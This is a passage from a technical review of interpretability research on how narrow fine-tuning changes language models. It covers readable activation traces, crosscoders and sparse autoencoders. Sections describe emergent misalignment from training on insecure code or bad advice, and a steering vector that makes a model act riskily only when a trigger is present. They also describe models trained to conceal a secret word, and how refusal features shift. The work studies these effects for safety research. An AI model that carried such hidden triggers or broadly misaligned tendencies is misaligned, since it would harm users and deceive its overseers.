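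This shows that the direction is fixed, but the length and sign of the shift could still vary, because the absolute value of the cosine ignores both. A stricter test is to replace the adapter with a single constant vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained such a vector directly on the risk task, and it worked at least as well as LoRA.

A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the context. In another task, the model had to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. A constant vector at the last token produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The vector probably changes the queries of later attention heads so that they attend to the trigger if there is one. Restoring the original queries in every layer stopped the trigger from working.

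### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Julian Minder and colleagues, tested for constant shifts in 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to conceal a secret word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats.

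The team ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five tokens j, they averaged the difference between the two residual streams in the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j,n}-h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right)$$

Averaging across texts removes most of the variation specific to each text, leaving an estimate of the constant shift. In most comparisons, the original model was already a chat model, so the difference between it and the fine-tuned model reflects only the narrow training.

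Patchscope decodes the vector by inserting it into a prompt that repeats words and recording which words the model then predicts. At the position that worked best, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject. For the Gemma 3 1B model fine-tuned on false claims about cakes, the top token was "Culinary".

They also added a scaled version of the vector to the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. The answers became more like the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model produced a baking method.

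To measure how informative these results were, Minder and colleagues gave them to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to identify the subject of each model's training. Some versions of the agent could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A control version received only the models' ordinary answers.

| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Identified the broad subject | Identified specific details |
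|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded tokens and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the activation results was more than twice as good at finding the subject, even with a tenth of the prompts. The paper also reports that it was 30 times better at finding details, but that ratio is imprecise because the control almost never succeeded. Grades did not fall significantly when the team compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model instead, which adds all the changes from chat training to the difference. The team tested this only for false facts, in two models.

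The shift also affects predictions. The team replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along this one direction with the original model's and left everything else unchanged. Loss on the training data rose in all three models tested. On unrelated text, loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been making their predictions worse there. In Gemma 3 1B, loss on unrelated text rose slightly, about as much as with control directions. The team interprets the shift as a form of overfitting.

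### What happens when the training data are mixed

If the shift survives because nothing penalises it on unrelated text, adding such text to the training data should shrink it. Minder and colleagues mixed as many as 80,000 ordinary web texts into a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially. With equal numbers of web texts and documents, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject.

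A simple model of the trade-off predicts a slower decline. Suppose the loss on the narrow data is ½(b − 1)² for a shift of size b, and the loss on web text is ½b². With m web texts per narrow document, the best constant shift is

$$b=\frac{1}{1+m}$$

This gives 0.91 for one web text per ten documents and 0.5 for equal numbers. The observed decline is faster, which suggests that mixing does more than shrink a constant. A model trained on both kinds of text can lower both losses by shifting its activations only on the narrow subject. The shift would then still occur when the model reads about cakes, but it wouldn't show up in measurements on unrelated text.

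In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in the smallest dose of web text reduced the traces to the level of the original model, but it also made the fine-tuning less effective at instilling the false facts. This trade-off was milder in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

The team found few or no readable traces after ordinary chat training, and intermediate ones in vision-language models adapted to a particular field. They warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for broadly tuned ones. Researchers often train a secret or a harmful tendency into a model to test whether an interpretability method can find it. If that training leaves a trace that is readable when the model processes any web page, success may be weak evidence that the method would work on a commercial chat model.

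Chat training could add a constant shift without leaving readable traces. Chat examples cover many subjects but share the style of an assistant's answer, and a shift towards that style might not decode into words that identify a subject.

Researchers can also isolate activation differences that don't depend on the prompt without averaging over random web text, by measuring them at tokens before the user's message. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so these differences are exactly the same whatever the user asks. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the most informative differences at these tokens in chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

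### Emergent misalignment in small models

The best-known side effect of narrow fine-tuning is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on code with hidden security flaws, and some then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48.

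Also in 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, using datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Another model scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

Rates of misaligned answers seem to be low in smaller models. *Position* (2026) cites rates below 10% for Turner and colleagues' Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models trained on the extreme sports data. But in its own experiment, 5.9% of the coherent answers from a model trained on harmless, unusual aesthetic preferences also counted as misaligned. A rate of 5% after training on bad advice is therefore weak evidence that the badness of the advice caused the misalignment. Experiments on small models need a control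 trained on harmless data in the same format.

Schreiber and Goldstein included such a control by comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. Only two of their 12 open models became more misaligned with both random seeds, and both have over 200 billion parameters. The effect grew with model size (correlation 0.67). Their smallest model has 4 billion parameters, so the experiment didn't cover the sizes this report is about. They also cite an earlier study by Dickson of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though not significantly.

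The choice of training data makes it harder to compare model sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results in which fine-tuning on medical data made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned and at most 9% of Qwen3-8B's, while fine-tuning on insecure code had no effect on the 32B model. If insecure code doesn't misalign a small model, the reason may therefore be the dataset more than the model's size.

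Fine-tuning can also make answers less coherent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), coherence fell in all eight models tested, with the largest drop in Qwen3-8B. The misalignment rate is then based on fewer answers, which may not be representative.

### Rank-1 adapters and the abrupt change

Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. Such an adapter changes a layer's output by

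$$\Delta W\,x=b\,(a^\top x)$$

The adapter's shift always lies along b, and the input x determines only its size and sign, through aᵀx. The shift is roughly constant only if aᵀx is about the same for every input. A shift along one direction in one layer is therefore enough to make a model broadly misaligned. But the experiment can't show that training tends to produce a single direction, because the adapter allows no other solution.

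During training, Turner and colleagues saw a sharp transition in which the adapter's vector suddenly changed direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the risky financial advice. They compared the vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

$$c_t=\cos\left(v_{t+5}-v_t,\;v_{t-5}-v_t\right)$$

The value of c is −1 for a straight path and 1 for a complete reversal. If the vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), it turns at a right angle, so c is 0.

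When Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment, c rose suddenly at about step 200. They then trained the same model on good advice, followed by bad advice again, and saw no comparable rise in either phase. A sudden rise in c is therefore not a reliable sign of a change in alignment. It may instead occur because training has just started and the new adapter's direction has not yet stabilized.

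At first, the model also seemed immune to the second round of bad advice. Making the good answers about as long as the bad ones removed this immunity.

Misalignment also appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. The models that became misaligned, all with at least 30 billion parameters, had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. A steadily growing shift inside the model could produce this pattern, since it would first become statistically detectable at some particular step. The threshold in Turner and colleagues' protocol can make such a shift look more sudden. If alignment scores fall steadily from 90 to 20, hardly any answers count as misaligned until near the end.

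### Whether different datasets add the same direction

If separate training runs on different subjects all add the same direction, they probably all use some general structure the model already had. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported such convergence after averaging activations to obtain a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

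In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that this agreement came from the similarity of the datasets, which all pair requests for advice with bad answers. They extracted directions from 32-billion-parameter models trained on more varied data, including the same content rewritten as code.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
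| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

In the fourth row, only the format changed, but the cosine was still far below 0.8. Part of what looks like a misalignment direction may therefore represent the format of the training data.

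An intervention on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice supports the same conclusion. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3%, so the two directions are not interchangeable. Comparing these results with the effect of removing random directions would show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

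Li, Dai and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Fine-tuning could still have shifted the activations by the same amount on every prompt. For example, if an answer becomes harmful when some activation exceeds 0, adding 2 to that activation changes the answer to a prompt that starts at −1 but not to one that starts at −5.

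### Created, or present and amplified

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning amplifies a direction the model already has. If fine-tuning adds a constant vector b, the model already has a direction v for an "evil" persona, and b = αv, then fine-tuning is equivalent to steering along v. The argument is valid, but the premise that b = αv needs evidence, because b could equally point in a direction that the original model never used.

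The readable traces also don't show whether fine-tuning added a new direction or used one the base model already had. Minder and colleagues added their vectors to the fine-tuned models, whose later layers could have learned to respond to them. A low cosine similarity with a known direction in the base model isn't enough to show that a direction is new, because training could have found another existing direction with the same effect. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained several vectors for the same task from different seeds, the vectors were quite dissimilar but all worked.

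Two tests on the original base model help distinguish a direction that fine-tuning created from one it amplified. First, activations along the direction must track the concept. For example, they should be higher on reckless advice than on careful advice about the same subject. Second, adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and removing it should impair what the base model already does with the concept, while random directions of the same size should do neither. If the direction passes both tests, fine-tuning amplified something already present. If it fails both but works in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning probably created it, provided that a positive control succeeds in the base model.

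*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closest to this test, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The original model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in each of four subject areas. The subspaces for different subject areas overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

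The more strongly these directions were added to the untouched model, the more often it gave misaligned answers, up to 45.4% of the time. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. Removing the directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%.

This is strong evidence that the structure existed before the narrow fine-tuning and can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that narrow fine-tuning works by amplifying it. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on, so it may have had no narrow behaviour to generalise. When Nadaf removed them only after fine-tuning, 36% of the misalignment disappeared, and the rest may depend on other directions.

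If fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona, the model should behave like one whose prompt tells it to be evil. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in four models. After fine-tuning, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data in all four. With an evil prompt, the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged close to zero, which they take as evidence against the persona explanation. But the models differed widely. In Olmo the correlation was about −0.65 under both conditions, whereas in Gemma it was −0.84 after fine-tuning and 0.69 with the prompt. The persona explanation may therefore fit some models better than others.

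Nadaf extracted his directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they could come from pretraining or from later alignment training. Two other studies suggest that pretraining matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how misaligned a model would be on particular questions from the pretrained model's activations on those questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of misaligned data in pretraining. For a task that was hard to learn, more of this data made later misalignment spread further to other tasks, relative to its strength on the trained task. For an easy task, the amount made little difference.

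None of these experiments applies both parts of the test to a base model of up to 3 billion parameters. Qwen3 1.7B would be a good candidate, because its base version is public and Minder and colleagues have already compared it with versions trained on false facts. A direction for cakes would probably pass, since a base model has to represent cakes to predict recipes. A direction that makes a model assert one particular false fact about baking is a harder case, because it would have been of little use for predicting the pretraining text.

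## Comparing sparse features before and after fine-tuning

An averaged activation difference gives a single direction, which may combine many separate changes. Sparse dictionaries split activations into thousands of narrower features, so a researcher can check whether each one exists in the base model, the fine-tuned model or both. The results depend heavily on the method. Early versions of this comparison reported thousands of features that seemed new in chat models, but many turned out to be in the base model too.

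### One dictionary for one model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used this version:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes an activation for every feature. The TopK sparsity rule keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder has one vector per feature. It multiplies each vector by that feature's activation and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ.

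Suppose the biases are zero, a "baking" feature has activation 3 and vector (1, 0), and a "question" feature has activation 2 and vector (0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction is 3(1, 0) + 2(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6). If h is (4, 2), the squared error is 0.2. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features and allowed only 100 to be active at once. This limit tends to make each feature specialise, for example in Python code.

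Two SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same model, so training separate SAEs on the original and fine-tuned models and matching their features would be a poor way to compare the models. EleutherAI trained pairs of SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. After the best one-to-one matching, the feature pairs fell into two groups, and only one group had high similarity. A feature without a match in the fine-tuned model may therefore be due to the seed rather than the fine-tuning.

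### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids this problem by training one dictionary on both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations at each token into one activation f for each feature j:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{tuned}}\cdot h^{\text{tuned}}+b_j\big)$$

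ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each model then has its own decoder vectors d, which reconstruct its activations from the shared f:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}+b^{\text{tuned}}$$

The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors E to an L1 penalty, which makes active features costly in proportion to the length of their decoder vectors:

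$$\mathcal L=E^{\text{base}}+E^{\text{tuned}}+\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big)$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only one model, its vector for the other model should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$R_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

| Length in base model | Length in fine-tuned model | R | Usual interpretation |
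|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Fine-tuned model only |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Mostly base model |

R compares only the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors, so the vectors could point in different directions even when R = 0.5. The cosine between them would show whether they do.

### Why early counts of new features were too high

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They counted a feature as "chat-only" if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector (R of at most 0.17). The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 such features out of 73,728. They identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look chat-only when it isn't.

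In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a base vector to zero when it should be short but nonzero. Suppose a feature with activation 1 stands for a concept that has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the error is squared and μ is 0.6, the best length n for a concept of strength c minimises (c − n)² + 0.6n, which gives n = c − 0.3. The chat vector then has length 0.7 and the base vector has length 0, so R is 0, whereas the true strengths would give 0.23.

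In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. A shared feature with activation 2 and a vector of length 1 for each model adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty, before multiplying by μ. Two separate features with the same activation add 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favour the shared version.

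To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues tested how well each chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They kept the feature's activations and its chat vector fixed, and found the scale β that fitted best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}}$$

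A ratio ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. If the feature is active on 100 tokens and the base model has the same concept at full strength on 60 of them, ν is about 0.6. It would also be about 0.6 if the base model had the concept on all 100 tokens at 60% strength, so ν alone doesn't show whether the concept is rarer or weaker in the base model.

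Fitting β separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction error and to its reconstruction shows which problem occurred. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the base model's reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, other features represent the concept, so it is in the reconstruction.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, fixes this. For a batch of n tokens, it multiplies each activation by the total length of the feature's decoder vectors and keeps the activations with the nk largest products. It does not penalize length, so short vectors need not shrink to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because that would use two of the nk places instead of one.

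The table compares the two rules, counting a new feature as false if ν exceeds 0.6.

| Models compared | New features, L1 | False | New features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
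| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller numbers still depend on where researchers put the cut-off. Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features in Gemma 2 2B with the lowest R separately for shrinkage and decoupling. With a strict limit of 0.2 on both ratios, 301 features passed, and with a limit of 0.6, 2,035 did. For the L1 crosscoder, 13 and 982 features passed at the same limits. So the L1 version overcounted new features and missed many that were specific to the chat model. Similarly, finding zero new features after medical training means only that none passed the cut-off for R.

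### The chat features that remain in Gemma 2 2B

The 134 BatchTopK features are mostly easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Others respond to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, jokes, or the requested length of an answer. Several concern refusal but have different triggers. One responds to harmful instructions, while another responded to a hostile remark about a nationality but not to a question about building a bomb.

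About 40% of these features are active mainly on the chat template's tokens, so part of what looks new may reflect the format more than any new concept.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the features matter by feeding the chat model's later layers the base model's activations plus the contributions of selected features. They used KL divergence to measure how close the resulting predictions came to those of the intact chat model. Of the 3,176 features, the half with the lowest R closed 50% of the gap at the start of an answer, while the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, R did not predict which features mattered.

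Using the whole BatchTopK dictionary closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer and 59% over full answers. But over full answers, transferring the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than transferring its reconstruction, so the dictionary does not capture a large part of what chat training changed.

Even a genuine chat-only feature need not be a new concept. For example, the base model might use a "danger" direction when it reads crime stories, while the chat model uses it for both crime stories and users' requests. Only the chat model would then have this direction active on requests, so the crosscoder would need a feature with a chat vector and no base vector. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish this case from a newly learned concept. Features in their L1 crosscoder suggest that this happens. It contained 109 pairs, each with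 one base-only and one chat-only feature, whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and the two features were active mainly in different contexts in 60% of these pairs.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is harder to detect

BatchTopK still favours shared features, because they reduce the error in both models. A feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is favoured over one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it changes activations so slightly that a feature representing the change hardly affects the loss.

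Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (10, 10) to (10, 11), and a crosscoder reconstructs both as (10, 10). The reconstruction omits the whole effect of fine-tuning, but its squared error is only 1, or about 0.2% of the two vectors' combined squared length of 421.

Delta-Crosscoder, the method of Kassem and colleagues, adds a loss for the difference itself:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}})-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2$$

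N is the 80% of the dictionary reserved for features that may differ between the models. The remaining 20% is for shared features, which can't contribute to the sum. In the example, this loss is 0 when the crosscoder captures the change and 1 when it doesn't.

The training text also makes the change easier to see. Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the answers. The two sets of answers differ because of the fine-tuning, so the models' activations differ more on them than on ordinary text.

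Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten narrowly trained models. A method succeeded on a model if it produced a feature that changed the relevant behaviour and responded to fitting examples. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with some features set aside as shared succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK versions succeeded on about four. To check for false discoveries, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every R in the reserved part of the dictionary lay between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because identical models produce no differences. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary text would show whether the method also avoids mistaking harmless changes for the cause of a behaviour.

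Most of the ten models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two trained on false facts are probably smaller. The paper calls them "Llama 3.2 8B", a size that doesn't exist, but their dictionaries imply a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which matches Llama 3.2 1B.

One of these two models had learned false facts about baking. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for a cake, but it agreed with the claim once the team added the vector they had found. The original model's later layers could therefore already respond to this vector, although the paper includes no comparison with random vectors.

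### Existing features that respond to new inputs

A simpler approach is to train an SAE on the base model alone and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* that this worked surprisingly well in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. When they replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions, the loss was close to the loss with an SAE trained on the chat model.

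They also found two exceptions. The SAEs failed to reconstruct activations of unusual size, such as those at the opening token. These were less than 1% of activations, but failing to reconstruct them caused errors in the rest of the text, as one would expect if later tokens depend on an attention sink. The SAEs also didn't transfer in the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

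Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from web text to chat text in the base model raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model then added only 2 to 3%, so most of the loss in quality came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning. Quality barely fell in the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their pretraining data already included many conversations.

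Galichin and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to "feature drift", in which fine-tuning mostly leaves the features in place but changes when they are active. To test this, they selected the tokens at which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of all tokens, and divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a ratio of 0.1 means they share only about 18.

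Low overlap partly results from selecting the tokens that changed most. TopK also makes small changes look larger, because a feature just above the cut-off can drop out when its activation falls slightly. Adding random noise to the base activations, equal in size to the change from fine-tuning, would provide a baseline.

The refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence. For each model, the team ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The two models shared only five of their top 64 features. The team then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from the vectors of each set of 64 features.

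| Features chosen from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | About 70% | Below 5% |

Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's features worked about as well as removing the true refusal direction. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made existing features active on harmful instructions, and these features can control refusal. However, the team read the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a line break after the instruction. Some of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from the format.

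*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how to follow such changes over many checkpoints with a single fixed SAE. It defines drift as the change in a feature's mean activation and also tracks how often the feature is active. Both numbers are necessary because features that are active at different rates can have the same mean. A feature active on 10% of examples with strength 2 has a mean of 0.2, as does one active on 20% with strength 1.

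### What a base model's dictionary can't show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model has no feature for a concept that only the fine-tuned model represents. Any change detected with it will therefore appear as drift in existing features, even if fine-tuning added a new one. Studies also need to report the SAE's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model, because that error may contain the new direction.

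The reconstruction error may be small even if the base dictionary misses a new direction that matters. Suppose the dictionary covers only the first two of three dimensions, and fine-tuning changes an activation from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 1). The dictionary misses the new component, but the unexplained share of the squared length is only 1/26, or about 4%. The 2 to 3% increase that Galichin and colleagues measured therefore does not rule out new features.

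They also report that, at tokens where the models diverged, the SAE's error on the chat activations was 30 to 70% as large as the difference between the two models. They interpret this as success because it is below 100%, but the unexplained part is still comparable in size to the change they want to explain. Reporting the error on the base activations at the same tokens would show how much of the error on the chat activations is ordinary SAE error. In the refusal experiment, a cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length.

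A low reconstruction error wouldn't prove that fine-tuning created no new features either. If the dictionary contains features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning creates one along (1, 1), the SAE can reconstruct it perfectly by activating both old features. A dictionary of 65,536 vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions allows many such combinations.

The two approaches are therefore biased in opposite directions. A crosscoder can count an old direction that activates on new inputs as a new feature, and a base SAE can describe a new direction as a combination of old ones. This may be why Minder and colleagues found chat-specific refusal features in Gemma 2 2B, while Galichin and colleagues explained refusal in the same model using existing features. If the crosscoder's refusal vectors closely match single vectors in the base SAE, the two studies are probably describing the same drift.

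### Four fine-tuning tasks in Gemma 3 1B

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of fine-tuning tasks in a small model. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a single task, and used public SAEs to compare them with the original. The original was already instruction-tuned, so the results concern additional fine-tuning rather than the step from a base model to a chat model.

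The table gives two cosine similarities between each final model and the original. The first is for the raw activations, and the second is for the feature activations in an SAE with 262,144 features.

| Task | Training examples | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
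| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 2,000 | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Features changed far more than raw activations, especially in layer 22. Chopra takes this as evidence that meaning changed substantially even though activations stayed stable. Part of the difference may arise because the raw activations share a large component that the SAE's bias removes. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but if the bias removes the 10 they share, the remaining parts have a cosine of 0. The study doesn't report how much random changes of the same size would alter the features, or the reconstruction errors for the fine-tuned models.

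To find out which features changed, Chopra computed the main directions of activation change in layers 7 and 22. He moved the original activations along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. For directions that switched unusually many features, he took the ten features that switched most often and used a language model to sort them by their published descriptions.

In layer 22, features related to computer code were the largest group after training on sentence pairs (40%) and on mathematics (25%), although neither task involves programming. In layer 7, half of the features for mathematics had no obvious purpose. Each percentage is based on only 10 or 20 features, so 40% is four features.

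Such side effects may occur because features overlap in activation space. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that amplifying one feature also strengthens others in proportion to their similarity to it. The SAE may also contribute. For tool calling in layer 22, the share of unrelated features fell from 42.5% with 16,384 features to 12% with 262,144, which suggests that smaller dictionaries combine separate concepts into one feature.

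Chopra claims that safety training mainly affects early layers. It switched 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, whereas no other task switched more in layer 7 than in layer 22. But he took ten features per unusual direction, so these totals represent only three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The similarities in the table are evidence against his claim. After safety training, features changed much more in layer 22 than in layer 7, as they did for every other task, and those in layer 7 changed slightly less than they did for mathematics or sentence pairs. With one model and a single run per task, a difference of two directions is too little to establish that safety training affects the layers differently from other tasks.

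## How model size and family change the picture

Fine-tuning can only preserve or change structure that pretraining has built, and models of different sizes start with different structure. Some differences that look like effects of size also come from the model family or the amount of pretraining text.

### What each size starts with

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) claims in its title that findings about circuits carry over between model sizes. Only findings about the roles that heads play can carry over, because a particular head in a 12-layer model has no counterpart in a 24-layer one. Both models might use an induction circuit to continue repeated patterns, but one might have a single head for each role while the other has several. Weakening one head would then do more damage in the model with a single head per role. Models of different sizes can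 therefore use the same algorithm and still respond differently to fine-tuning.

An effect can also stay about as strong across model sizes while its source changes. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied how attention in Llama models depends on position. These models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the rotation itself adds information only about the distance between two tokens, but attention scores still vary with absolute position. The researchers measured this effect as the extra variance that absolute position explains once distance is known. They then removed the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, and attributed whatever effect remained to the residual stream.

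| Model | Extra variance explained | Without the mask | Residual-stream share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0121 | 0.0022 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0135 | 0.0048 | 36% |

The two sources are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. The team measured attention scores before the softmax, but a head's own mask acts only at the softmax, so the mask's share must also reach the scores through activations from earlier layers.

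Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, compared sizes by the information in their activations Z. They estimated how much Z reveals about the input X and about the text that follows, Y, and took the ratio:

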